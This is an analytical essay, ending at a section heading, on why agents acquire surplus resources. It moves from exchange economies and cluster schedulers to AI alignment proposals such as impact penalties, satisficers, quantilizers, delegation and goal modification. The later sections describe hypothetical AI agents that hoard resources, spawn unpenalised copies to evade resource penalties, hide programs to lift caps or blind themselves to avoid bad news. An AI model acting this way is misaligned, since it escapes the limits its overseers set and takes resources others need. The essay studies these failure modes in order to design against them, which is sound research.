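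Polak (2016), in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, asks how large such gains can be. He mainly studies traders who lie about their preferences. Earlier work had shown that a Leontief trader can at most double its utility by lying when traders start with fixed sums of money. Polak finds no upper limit when they start with goods. But in his proof for Leontief utility, the false preferences are the same as the true ones. The two goods have equal total supplies, so every price ratio is an equilibrium, and the gain comes from moving from a bad equilibrium to a good one rather than from lying. For example, a trader with 99 per cent of x and 1 per cent of y ends up with about 2 per cent of the pairs if x costs a hundredth as much as y, and with half of them if the prices are equal. Polak's remark that gains from destroying goods can also be unlimited is more convincing. If the same trader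 destroys 1 per cent of all the x, y becomes free and the trader gets 98 per cent of the pairs that were originally possible.

Polak and Lahiri disagree about which kind of manipulation is more practical. Polak thinks it is easier to lie about preferences, because others can inspect physical goods and storing hidden ones may be expensive. Lahiri thinks tampering with goods is the more likely problem, because a useful lie about preferences requires knowing everyone else's preferences and holdings. The answer probably depends on how easily others can check what an agent owns.

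### Holding an input because others need it

With only two agents, it is odd to assume that both A and B take prices as given, especially when A has just destroyed goods to change them. B would more plausibly refuse to hand over y for nothing. If they instead bargain and split the pairs equally, each gets 5 pairs, and A's two extra units of x make no difference. If A destroys 3 units, there are only 9 pairs to split, and A's share falls to 4.5.

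The assumption that traders take prices as given would be more realistic if twelve people owned one unit of x each and ten people owned one unit of y each. But then three owners of x would have to destroy their only unit to benefit the other nine, and none of them would want to. The incentive to destroy goods is therefore strongest where one owner, or a group acting together, controls much of the supply and the market still sets prices by scarcity.

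Bargaining is a more ordinary reason to hold an input one doesn't need. Suppose each job needs 2 processors and 3 GB of memory. The agent has 30 processors and 30 GB, and a neighbour has 15 GB and no processors. The agent's ten idle processors and the neighbour's memory could together run five jobs that neither could run alone. If they share the gain equally, the agent trades 5 processors for 7.5 GB, after which it runs 12.5 jobs and the neighbour runs 2.5. With only 20 processors, the agent would have had no surplus to trade.

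The neighbour has leverage too. It knows that the processors are useless to the agent without a deal, so the agent can't credibly claim to have a better use for them. An agent with Cobb–Douglas utility would get some benefit from keeping the extra processors, and could reasonably ask for more in return. The Leontief agent's position depends on the neighbour being unable to get processors elsewhere and owning something the agent wants. If the agent had a cap of ten jobs, it would have no use for more memory and no reason to bargain. It also wouldn't need anything to bargain with if it could take the memory by force. Where a rule instead of a price decides who gets idle hardware, the agent's leverage depends on the rule.

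Now suppose a rival also has ten idle processors. The neighbour needs only ten, so the two owners compete to supply them. Either owner would rather accept a little memory than none, so the amount of memory the neighbour has to offer falls towards zero and the agent's gain of 2.5 jobs disappears. The agent would therefore give up almost 2.5 jobs to buy the rival's processors, even though it already has more than it can use. After the agent trades with the neighbour, ten processors would stay idle permanently, and the agent would have bought them only to stop the neighbour from getting them from anyone else.

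## Users of a shared computing cluster

In many organisations, users share one cluster of machines, and a program called a scheduler divides its processors and memory among them. Users don't pay for their share. They report what each task needs, and the scheduler uses a rule to decide who gets what. A user whose tasks need processors and memory in fixed proportions has no direct use for processors without matching memory, but may still ask for too many processors if doing so brings more memory.

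*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule under which users gain nothing by asking for too much. According to *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021), most schedulers in private clouds use either this rule or the simpler one-resource rule it extends. The basic theory models users as uncapped Leontief agents.

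### How the rule divides a cluster

A user's dominant resource is the one their tasks need most of, as a fraction of the cluster's total. Their dominant share is the fraction of that resource they hold. Whenever resources are free and tasks are waiting, the scheduler starts a task for the user with the smallest dominant share.

Suppose the cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, or 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's is processors. If A goes first, the scheduler takes five steps:

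| Step | Task goes to | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors used | Memory used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 GB |
| 2 | B | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 5 GB |
| 3 | A | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 9 GB |
| 4 | B | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 | 10 GB |
| 5 | A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 | 14 GB |

A runs three tasks and B runs two, and each has a dominant share of two thirds. Four gigabytes of memory stay idle because all the processors are in use.

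If tasks are divisible, a formula gives the result directly. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, scale each user's needs so that the dominant one equals 1. A then needs (1/2, 1) of processors and memory, and B needs (1, 1/6). If both users have a dominant share of x, they use 3x/2 of the processors and 7x/6 of the memory. Processors run out first, at x = 2/3. In general,

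x = 1 / maxᵣ Σᵢ dᵢᵣ

where dᵢᵣ is user i's scaled need for resource r.

### Why overstating needs does not pay

A rule is strategy-proof if no user can do better by misreporting their needs, whatever the others report. The next table applies the formula to several claims A might make while B tells the truth.

| A's claim per task | Dominant share | A receives | Tasks A can run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
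| 1 processor, 4 GB (true) | 2/3 | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 |
| 2 processors, 4 GB | 1/2 | 4.5 processors, 9 GB | 2.25 |
| 1 processor, 8 GB | 4/5 | 1.8 processors, 14.4 GB | 1.8 |
| 2 processors, 8 GB | 2/3 | 3 processors, 12 GB | 3 |

If a user doubles both reported needs, their allocation stays the same, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two needs. Overstating one need gets the user more of that input and less of the other.

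Parkes and colleagues give a short proof for the case where every user needs some of every resource. Suppose one user lies, and the common dominant share changes from x to x′:

- If x′ is no larger than x, the liar gets at most x′ of any resource, and so no more of their true dominant resource than before.
- If x′ is larger than x, every other user gets more of everything. Some resource ran out when everyone was honest, and the others now take more of it, so less of it remains for the liar.

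In both cases, the liar gets no more of some resource they need. This step of the proof depends on Leontief preferences. The honest allocation contains no surplus, so a Leontief user can gain only by getting more of every input they need. A user who could substitute one input for another might accept less memory in return for enough extra processors.

Strategy-proofness doesn't guarantee that users ask only for what they need. If B claims 2 GB per task instead of 1, B gets two useless gigabytes and still runs two tasks. It also doesn't stop users from wanting a proportional surplus, and the proof that lying about needs doesn't help excludes lies about the number of users. If A could register as two users, each reporting its needs honestly, the formula would give the two accounts about 4.15 tasks in total instead of 3.

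### Rules that users have gamed

The slides for *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, include two real cases of users gaming other allocation rules. In the first, a cloud provider set separate quotas for the two kinds of task in MapReduce, a way of processing data in which "map" tasks work on separate pieces and "reduce" tasks combine the results. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they ran map work in their reduce slots. In the second, a search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80 per cent of the time. To look busy, users ran loops that did nothing.

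The slides don't include the companies' names or the number of users who did this, so these cases show only that it happens. The loops also show that users can inflate their measured use if the rule rewards high use, which is a problem for Ghodsi and colleagues' suggestion to measure what people use instead of asking them.

More carefully designed rules can also reward false claims. One such rule gives every user an equal part of each resource and lets them trade in a competitive market. In the example with 9 processors and 18 GB, B would then run about 1.64 tasks. Ghodsi and colleagues show that B can raise this to 1.8 by falsely claiming to need 2 GB per task. The claim makes memory more expensive, so A can afford fewer tasks and needs fewer processors, which leaves more for B. B also ends up with 1.8 GB of memory it cannot use. In this market, a Leontief user has a reason to acquire unmatched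 surplus even though it cannot sell it, because the claim changes the price.

Overstating a lesser need helps a user only if the overstatement is the right size, so the user needs to know what others require. *Multi-resource fairness* (2014) considers proportional fairness, a rule that picks the allocation from which no change would make users' percentage gains and losses add up to more than zero. In its example, a user who raises a claim for a lesser need from 1/2 to 2/3 increases their allocation from 2/3 to 3/4, but raising the claim to 1 reduces their allocation to 1/2.

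Users can more easily game a scheduler that only tries to keep as much hardware busy as possible. Ghodsi and colleagues describe two users who each need 1 processor and 2 GB of memory per task, on a cluster with 100 processors and 100 GB. If one claims to need 2 processors per task, the scheduler favours that user because their tasks appear to make fuller use of the machines.

An operator may still be tempted by such rules, because Dominant Resource Fairness can give low total output. Parkes and colleagues imagine a cluster with m resources, one specialist user for each resource, and a crowd of users who need all the resources equally. Giving each specialist all of the resource they need would produce a total utility of m, measured in dominant shares. The total falls towards 1 under Dominant Resource Fairness as the crowd grows. Parkes and colleagues also prove that every strategy-proof rule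 has a worst case about as bad as this.

That comparison is with the highest possible total, however unfairly it is divided. In *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, Lou and Luo (2026) instead compare rules with the best allocation in which nobody envies anyone else and everyone does at least as well as under an equal split. For two resources and n users, they find a strategy-proof rule for which this best fair total is at most 1 + 1/n times the rule's own total. With m ≥ 3 resources, no strategy-proof rule that guarantees everyone the value of an equal split can guarantee more than 1/m of the best fair total. A cluster divides at least processors, memory and bandwidth, so an operator who wants a better guarantee has to give some users a reason to lie or stop guaranteeing everyone the value of an equal split. These are worst-case limits, and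 ordinary workloads may lose much less.

### When over-claiming pays again

Many data-processing tasks can run with less memory if they get more processor time. Suppose that A values processors and memory according to a CES function with equal weights, and that 1 processor and 4 GB is still the balanced combination. An honest report gives A a utility of 3. If A claims 2 processors and 4 GB per task, its utility falls to 2.25 under perfect complements but rises to about 3.18 under Cobb–Douglas and 3.375 under perfect substitutes.

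When ρ = −10, which makes the resources nearly perfect complements, that claim is too large and lowers A's utility. But claiming about 1.07 processors per task would raise it by half a per cent. A small enough exaggeration raises A's utility at every finite ρ, because A gains two tasks' worth of processors for each task's worth of memory lost, and at the balanced point a task's worth of either adds the same utility. (This follows from the formulas, not from any of the papers.) In this example, then, strategy-proofness requires exact complementarity, but the gain from lying is tiny when the complementarity is nearly exact.

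Resale has a similar effect because it lets a Leontief user exchange surplus for the limiting input. When A claims 2 processors and 4 GB, 2.25 processors sit idle and A runs 0.75 fewer tasks. If A can trade idle processors for memory outside the cluster, A gains from over-claiming when each processor traded brings in more than 2 GB.

When users' needs change over time, applying Dominant Resource Fairness afresh in each period would give some users far more than others in the long run. Fikioris and colleagues study a version that equalises each user's total so far, and find that it mainly rewards asking for too little. In an example they take from earlier work, 8 units of one resource are available in each of three periods. Ann wants all 8 every time, Ben wants them in periods 1 and 3, and Cat wants them in period 2. If Ann is honest, she gets 4, 2 and 3 units, for a total of 9. If she claims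 to need nothing in period 1, Ben gets all 8. Because Ann's total is then lower than if she had been honest, she gets more in the later periods, with 4 units in period 2 and 6 in period 3, for a total of 10.

A user who lies about their needs can provably raise their total by at most half when there is only one resource. When there are several resources and users have equal priority, the limit is a factor of 1 + ρ, where ρ is the largest ratio between the liar's need for a resource and another user's need for it, and can be large. But the liar has to know everyone's future needs, and a wrong guess can leave them worse off. Asking for too much never helps if every user needs at least a little of every resource.

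Requesting resources they don't need can help users a great deal if some other users need none of a particular resource. In another example, Alice has no work in the first period but requests resources anyway. This leaves less for a large group of users who also need a second resource, which Alice never uses. That group then uses less of the second resource, so others take more of it and build up large totals. When Alice later competes with those others, the scheduler favours her because they have already had so much. The paper's formulas imply that she gains a third with four resources and about fourfold with ten. Alice does no work with what she takes in the first period, and takes it only because of how the scheduler will treat her rivals later.

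Users can also help each other by claiming resources they don't need. Parkes and colleagues describe five users, one of whom needs only the second of three resources. This user falsely claims to need the third as well, and receives a quarter of it. That uses up the third resource, so another user who needs it has to stop early. This leaves more of the other resources for the liar's ally, whose share rises from a half to two thirds. The liar has no use for the third resource but loses nothing by taking it, so it could do this as a favour or for payment.

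Metin (2025) claims in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* that users can get more resources under the original rule by inflating their demands. This need not conflict with the proof of strategy-proofness, because when A claims 8 GB per task, A also receives more memory than before but can run fewer tasks.

The proof also leaves out delay. In practice, a user who gives up machines may have to wait to get them back. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2013), in *Preemptive ReduceTask Scheduling for Fair and Fast Job Completion*, found that small jobs on Hadoop, a widely used MapReduce system, were starved of reduce slots because large jobs held on to them. A user who expects such a wait has a reason to keep idle machines in reserve, or to claim machines before having work to run on them. The finding is evidence that the delay occurs, but not that users over-claim because of it.

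### How much users over-request

*UBIS Utilization aware cluster scheduling* reports that over one week, use of both processors and memory on a 2,200-machine production cluster at Yahoo! stayed below 50 per cent, even when the scheduler had allocated the whole cluster. At those times, users were holding more than half of the hardware without using it.

Some of that gap may be unavoidable. A task that usually needs 2 GB but sometimes needs 4 has to reserve 4 to be sure of finishing, so on average much of that memory sits idle. The paper says that users often accept default settings, estimate their peak needs cautiously, or copy the requirements of other jobs known to work, and it doesn't attribute the gap to gaming. A strategy-proof rule wouldn't prevent this kind of over-requesting, because someone who doesn't know whether a task will need 3 GB or 6 can honestly ask for 6.

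## An agent with one bounded task and uncertain supplies

A cluster user who asks for 6 GB because a task might need it is keeping a reserve, even though the user wants only to finish that one task. An agent with a capped objective can have the same reason to ask for more. Suppose its only task needs ten working processors, and its utility is 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. An expected-utility maximiser will maximise the probability of completing the task, and one more processor can nearly always raise that probability a little, even when success is already likely.

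### The cauldron and the million paperclips

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with the sorcerer's apprentice from the Disney film. Mickey orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron by 1 pm, and the broomstick's utility reaches its maximum of 1 when the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full. The goal is limited to a small region and a short time, and a few buckets of water should be enough. But the broomstick's cameras may be faulty or its memory corrupted, so it can never be certain that the cauldron is full. Because another bucket always makes success slightly more likely, the broomstick puts in as much effort as it can and floods the workshop.

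Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips has the same problem, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) raises the target to a million. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that an AI whose goal is at least a million paperclips makes extra ones in case it has miscounted, but an AI whose goal is exactly a million would miss its target by making extra, so it puts its resources into checking instead.

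These examples involve two kinds of uncertainty. Some supplies may fail before the agent finishes, and the agent may wrongly believe it has finished. The first is easier to quantify.

### How large a reserve is worth having

Suppose that each processor works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and that the agent must choose how many to hold before it knows which ones work. If it holds n, the probability that at least ten work is

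P(n) = Σ C(n, j) × 0.9^j × 0.1^(n−j), summed from j = 10 to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j processors out of n.

| Processors held | Probability of success | Gain from the last one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| 11 | 0.697 | 0.349 |
| 12 | 0.889 | 0.192 |
| 13 | 0.966 | 0.077 |
| 14 | 0.991 | 0.025 |
| 15 | 0.998 | 0.007 |
| 16 | 0.9995 | 0.002 |

If the agent loses 0.01 of utility for each processor it acquires, it stops at 14, because the fourteenth adds 0.025 and the fifteenth would add only 0.007. Without that loss, it would keep acquiring processors indefinitely.

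Almost any cost is enough to stop it, though. At a cost of one millionth per processor, the agent holds 20, and at one billionth it holds 24. At the other extreme, a cost above about 0.074 makes the whole task not worth attempting, and just below that cost the agent holds 13. So over the whole range from 0.074 down to a billionth, the reserve grows only from three processors to fourteen. (These figures follow from the formula, as do the other calculations in this section unless a source is named.)

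The agent keeps a smaller reserve if it gets credit for partial success than if the task is all-or-nothing, where falling one processor short is as bad as having none. Suppose it has ten jobs that need one processor each, and each job is worth a tenth of a point. If each processor it acquires subtracts 0.01 points, it stops at 12, because the thirteenth would add slightly less than that. The same calculation applies to an uncapped agent that has only enough memory for ten jobs, with the deduction scaled to match.

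Failures often have a common cause. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the building loses power, adding processors there cannot raise the probability of success above 0.98. With 14 processors, a second power supply that almost never fails would add nearly 0.02 to that probability, about twice what another processor costs. Shared risks can therefore lead the agent to want different kinds of resources as well as more of the same kind.

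### When every input must be sufficient

Complementarity makes success less likely, because a shortage of any one input stops the task. Suppose the task needs ten working units each of processors and memory, and each unit works with probability 0.9. With 12 of each, the probability of success is 0.889 × 0.889, or 0.79. If the task needs ten different inputs, the probability is only 0.71 even with 13 units of each.

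How this affects the reserve depends on what the agent is trying to do. If it has to reach a 0.95 probability of success, it needs 13 units when there is one input and 146 when there are ten. That is a reserve of 3 units in the first case and an average of 4.6 per input in the second. But if the agent compares benefits with costs, complementarity doesn't enlarge the reserve of any single input. An extra processor helps only if all the other inputs turn out to be sufficient, so its benefit is

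(gain in the chance of enough processors) × (chance of enough of everything else)

Since the second factor is at most 1, each unit is worth no more than it would be if processors were the only input. At a cost of 0.001 per unit, the agent holds 16 units of each input, whether the task needs one input or ten. At 0.01 per unit, an agent that needs ten inputs does not attempt the task, because even the minimum of 100 units would cost as much as the task is worth.

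Uncertainty can also make the agent want more of one input alone. If processors fail a tenth of the time and memory never does, the agent holds 14 processors and ten units of memory at a cost of 0.01 each. On average 12.6 of the processors work, so more than two working processors sit idle. An inspector would see what looks like unmatched surplus, but the task requires fixed proportions among the inputs that work, so the agent has to hold extra processors to allow for failures.

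### Doubt about whether the task is finished

Now suppose the agent believes it has finished but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong. Each check of its work finds and corrects nine out of ten hidden failures. The first check adds 0.009 to the probability of success, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If each check reduces the agent's utility by 0.0001, the agent stops after two checks. If each check reduces it by a billionth, the agent stops after seven.

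This assumes that each check is independent of the last. Looking again through a faulty camera doesn't help, and an agent that suspects its own memory can't settle the matter by remembering harder. It may need new instruments, then ways to test those instruments, and each remaining doubt may be more expensive to remove. Suppose that its doubt falls only in inverse proportion to the resources R that it uses, and that each unit of resources costs k. It then maximises

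1 − 0.01/R − kR

which gives R = √(0.01/k). At a cost of a millionth per unit, it uses 100 units, and at a millionth of a millionth, it uses 100,000. With independent checks, the same fall in cost would take it only from four checks to ten.

Arbital relies on Cromwell's rule, the principle that a reasoner should never assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to something that evidence could bear on. The rule implies that some doubt always remains, but it doesn't determine how quickly resources reduce it. Bostrom's agent would use vast resources only if they took it almost no effort to acquire and its last doubts were very hard to remove. An AI with self-copying probes might meet the first condition. The second is harder to judge, because little is known about how a very capable agent would assess the reliability of its own senses.

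Acting on tiny doubts also creates risks. An agent that covers a continent with computers to recount its paperclips might provoke people to attack it, or cause an accident that destroys the paperclips. Either seems more likely than an error that thousands of recounts have missed. These risks give it a reason to stop if it still has something to lose, such as paperclips that must remain intact or another batch to make next year. If its only goal is to have made the paperclips at some point, later accidents can't make it fail.

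### Deadlines and future tasks

A deadline limits some of this. If the cauldron must be full at 1 pm, the broomstick can't raise its chance of success by pouring water at 2 pm, and a factory that takes a year to build is useless to it. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, notes that short time horizons and goals that need few resources make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable relative to working directly on the task. Asking for a result "as soon as possible" doesn't have the same effect, because the agent would do the task first but could then spend any amount of time making sure it had succeeded.

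Many useful agents will have more tasks to do after the current one. Suppose an agent has to do the same task every day, using one day's supplies, and each day's delivery fails with probability 0.1. The agent can keep a store and refill it whenever a delivery arrives. With two days' supplies in the store, it first misses a task after about three years on average, when three deliveries in a row fail. With five days' supplies, the average is about 3,000 years. A small store is therefore enough for most purposes. But if the agent's goal is to do the task every day forever, no store of fixed size is enough, because a long enough run of failures will eventually happen. The agent has to keep enlarging its store, though it can do so very slowly.

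The size of future tasks may also be uncertain. An agent that has to run two jobs today and may have to run twenty tomorrow has a reason to keep enough of every input for twenty. Because this reserve is a proportional surplus, fixed proportions don't discourage it. Capping each task doesn't help either if the next task could be any size.

If the agent doesn't know what proportions future tasks will need, it has a reason to hold unmatched inputs too. Suppose that tomorrow's ten jobs will all be of the same kind, each needing either 2 processors and 3 GB or 3 processors and 2 GB. To be ready for both kinds, the agent needs 30 processors and 30 GB. Whichever kind arrives, 10 processors or 10 GB will be idle.

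### Charging for resources and side effects

One remedy is to add a penalty for resources to the objective. In the example with independent failures, the designer doesn't have to choose the penalty carefully, because any value from a billionth to 0.07 gives a reserve of three to fourteen processors. Deciding what the penalty should cover is harder, because an agent that is penalized for buying processors but not for borrowing them will borrow them.

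An impact penalty is broader because it lowers the agent's score for changes to the world in general. Arbital notes that the broomstick still lacks one. With a suitable penalty, the broomstick would lose more by flooding the workshop than it would gain by being slightly surer that the cauldron was full.

The penalty is hard to define. If it counts every difference from what would have happened had the broomstick done nothing, it counts the wet floor, but also any tea that Mickey makes with the water. The broomstick would then have a reason to stop him from making tea. A penalty that leaves out everything other people do with the water avoids this, but it may also leave out harm that the broomstick knew its work would lead them to cause.

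A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests a simpler solution, which is to tell the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without preventing the world from going on as usual. The commenter argues that an AI that can understand "make ten paperclips" should be able to understand the rest. That is a reasonable reply to the worry that the AI won't understand, but as the summary points out, an AI can know what people meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Someone still has to put "as usual" into the objective, and what should count as a breach of it is less clear than what should count as a paperclip.

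Another commenter proposes limiting the energy the AI uses or the matter it moves. These are easier to measure than impact in general, but the commenter recognises that the limit would somehow have to cover everything under the AI's control. Otherwise the AI could stay within the limit by getting another machine to do the work.

### Stopping at a good enough plan

A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Arbital suggests that the broomstick should accept any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. In the processor example, 13 processors give a success probability of 0.966, so an agent with this rule can stop there even if more processors are free.

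The agent doesn't have to stop at 13 processors, however, because 14 would also pass, and so would a million. According to Arbital, flooding the workshop would satisfy the broomstick's rule, and the broomstick could even destroy the world after 1 pm without breaking it. The rule removes the reason to keep doing more but doesn't forbid excess. A designer could tell the agent to choose the cheapest acceptable plan, which here is 13 processors, but the agent would then be minimising cost and could look for plans whose costs the objective leaves out.

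Whether the designer applies the cap before or after taking the expectation also matters. Suppose an agent is content once it expects nine paperclips. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post discussed below, points out that this agent would accept a 10^−100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is ten. If the designer instead caps utility at nine paperclips before taking the expectation, the gamble is worth almost nothing. Arbital's rule avoids the problem because its utility is either 0 or 1, so an expected utility of 0.95 requires a 95 per cent chance of success.

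The comments also discuss an agent with several targets. A reply there claims that the targets can be reduced to one by taking the smallest margin, so that the agent aims for

E[min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)] > 0

where each N is the target for the corresponding U. This has the same form as Leontief utility, but it is stricter than asking for each target to be met on average. Suppose someone needs nine left shoes and nine right shoes, and a plan gives an even chance of 12 left and 7 right or the reverse. The expected number of each is 9.5, so the plan meets both targets on average, but it never gives more than seven pairs. For complements, the stricter rule is the right one.

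According to another reply, an agent required to stay above its threshold in future might blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that it never received information that lowered its estimate.

### Choosing at random among good plans

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduces Jessica Taylor's proposal for "quantilizers". The proposal is motivated by the harm a maximiser can do when its utility function omits something its operators care about. The announcement's example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a set of ordinary plans, each with a probability, and ranks them by expected utility. It then picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping the plans' relative probabilities.

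Suppose that when people do the ten-processor task, 20 per cent hold 10 processors, 30 per cent hold 11, 25 per cent hold 12, 15 per cent hold 13 and 9 per cent hold 14. The remaining 1 per cent seize a warehouse containing thousands. Seizing the warehouse gives the highest probability of success, so a maximiser would always do it.

| Fraction q | Chance of seizing the warehouse | Probability of success |
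| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (copies people) | 1% | 0.745 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.933 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.992 |
| 0.01 | 100% | almost 1 |

Choosing from the best fraction q of plans multiplies the probability of any plan by at most 1/q, so the quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary plans. This holds even if nobody has identified which plans are harmful, whereas an impact penalty needs a measure of harm. But the limit is useful only if the original plans are fairly safe. If one plan in a million would destroy a city, making it ten times as likely may be unacceptable.

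The limit also applies to one choice at a time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a 2 per cent chance of seizing the warehouse on each task, and if it chooses afresh for 50 such tasks, the chance that it does so at least once is 64 per cent. Making it choose one plan for the whole series avoids this, but the starting set then has to contain good long-term plans. If people have never managed the task, the set may contain very few successful plans, and a quantilizer needs a small q to find them, which gives less protection.

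### Why a satisficer might build a maximiser

Even an agent that would stop at 13 processors might create another agent that doesn't. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer capable of improving itself has an easy way to reach its target, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. In general,

E[U | a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists]

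because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Armstrong allows an exception where others punish an agent for being a maximiser. If becoming a maximiser is simple and the satisficer's other plans are complicated, he expects it to take the simpler route. He concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless very careful programming rules this out.

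The inequality shows that a maximiser would do at least as well, but a satisficer doesn't need to do as well as possible. If it already has 13 processors and a target of 0.95, it is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximiser, since either would satisfy its target. Armstrong's argument is more persuasive when the satisficer is below its target and can't see how to reach it by itself.

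In an example from one of the comments, Sally is a satisficer on a game show with a target of nine expected paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5. As a maximiser, she would wait for the ten and expect nine, so she has to become a maximiser to meet her target. She could avoid rewriting herself by choosing her whole strategy in advance and sticking to it. Armstrong accepts that such an agent needn't change but says it would already behave like a maximiser. That is true of Sally, because only the best strategy reaches her target, but an agent with several strategies that reach its target can still choose a modest one.

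The argument doesn't apply in the same way to an agent that maximises a capped objective. Armstrong already regards this agent as a maximiser, but it has a reason to keep its cap. Suppose it can run ten jobs for certain or take an even chance of running a hundred or none. An uncapped agent would gamble, because the gamble yields 50 jobs on average. An agent capped at ten would choose the certain ten, because it values a hundred jobs no more than ten and so values the gamble at only five. It would therefore want any successor to keep the cap, though it might also want the successor to be better at obtaining reserves.

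### Helpers that avoid the parent's costs

Delegation can also undermine a penalty on holding resources. Suppose an agent loses 0.01 of utility for each processor it holds, so the best it can do alone is to hold 14, for a net utility of 0.851. It can also rent a server, which lowers its utility by 0.005, and run a copy of itself that doesn't have the penalty. The copy acquires processors until success is almost certain, and the original's net utility rises to about 0.995, because its penalty applies only to processors it holds itself.

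One reply is that delegation rarely carries so small a penalty. A designer can hold the agent responsible for whatever its helpers do, and in the example this is enough. If the agent loses 0.01 for each processor that the helper acquires, it would end up with only 0.755 even if the helper stopped at 24. The agent would do better to build no helper, or to build one with the same penalty.

Another reply is that an agent should have several goals, and that a helper devoting everything to one of them would damage the rest. This holds only if the helper's work interferes with the agent's other goals. Otherwise, the agent can pursue those goals itself while the helper keeps acquiring processors. A properly designed helper would also recognise that extra security brings diminishing returns, but the agent builds the helper, and it has a reason to build a restrained one only if its own objective includes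 the downsides of acquiring too much.

Arbital raises the related concern that an agent with a bounded task might still contain a process that tries to make the agent's use of memory as efficient as possible. That process could have an unlimited use for resources even though the main task doesn't.

### Whether an agent could control a stronger one

Gans argues that an AI would be wary of building a powerful helper for the same reason people should be wary of building a powerful AI. He uses a model of a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. An AI that is stronger than everyone else and still benefits from more resources takes them all. Gans notes that some would remain for people if the AI wanted less than the total, so a cap on what it wanted to hold would matter even in the jungle.

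He then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining more power requires an AI that specialises in accumulating power. If a paperclip-making AI switches on such a specialist, the specialist becomes stronger, takes the paperclip-maker's resources and uses them to gain more power. The paperclip-maker then makes no paperclips, so it does better to leave the specialist off. It can safely employ a research AI, because that AI doesn't accumulate power and the paperclip-maker can withhold resources from it.

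Gans considers whether the paperclip-maker could avoid the problem by giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it acquires. He argues that the specialist could never be certain it had finished, so it would keep accumulating power in case it needed more. The same doubt that makes Bostrom's AI keep counting paperclips might therefore also deter that AI from building a specialist.

The argument depends on the helper having different interests. A copy that wants the same ten processors working, and differs only in not being charged for acquiring them, is much less of a threat to its parent. If the copy takes all the parent's hardware and completes the task, the parent still scores 1. Gans also acknowledges that his result fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its goals, and he leaves open whether it can. His model therefore gives an agent a reason not to build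 a stronger agent it can't trust, but it doesn't show that agents will be unable to build ones they can trust.

### Competition and changes to the goal

An agent may change its own goal even if it would prefer to keep it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give three conditions under which this is likely. The agent must expect the change to leave it better off by its original goal, it must care how others treat it, and the others must be able to observe at least part of its utility function. For example, two agents must divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one visibly changes itself so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80, but if both make the change, they get nothing.

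Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than everyone around it to change little, since it needn't worry about how others treat it. They expect the most change where many agents with the same technology compete for resources they need to live, don't coordinate, and can't survive falling even slightly behind. Each agent then gains by giving more weight to influencing others and less to its original goals. Eventually nearly all the weight goes to influence, because the agents that kept more of their original goals have died.

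In such an environment, an agent content with 14 processors would probably have to change its objective if wanting more would help it compete, or lose to agents that had changed theirs. But the conditions are extreme, and Miller and colleagues support the conclusion with a simple example and an analogy with competing firms, not a full model. They also say that agents might agree to limit how much of their goals they give up, although each would worry that the others were cheating.

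An agent could try to protect its original goal from repeated changes. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip-maker that agrees to value thumbtacks as well, and later, under a threat, agrees to hate paperclips. Both changes look worthwhile at the time, but the second is a disaster by its original standard. To prevent this, the agent could use the first change to also make itself unwilling to accept any later change that would be a loss by that standard. Other agents might then trust it less, because part of its old goal would still control its behaviour.

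Pressure from others could also lead an agent to adopt a cap. If its neighbours feared that it would take their processors, it might gain more by visibly limiting how many it acquires than by keeping the option to expand. This follows from the same three conditions, though Miller and colleagues don't discuss caps. The neighbours would have to make sure that the agent hadn't hidden a program to remove the cap later, since it would benefit first from their trust and then from being free of the cap.

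## General models in which agents seek resources

The agents discussed so far have particular goals in particular settings. Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with almost any goal will tend to seek resources or power. Each proof assumes something about the form of the goal or about which goals are likely, and a fixed-proportions goal meets only some of these assumptions.

### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

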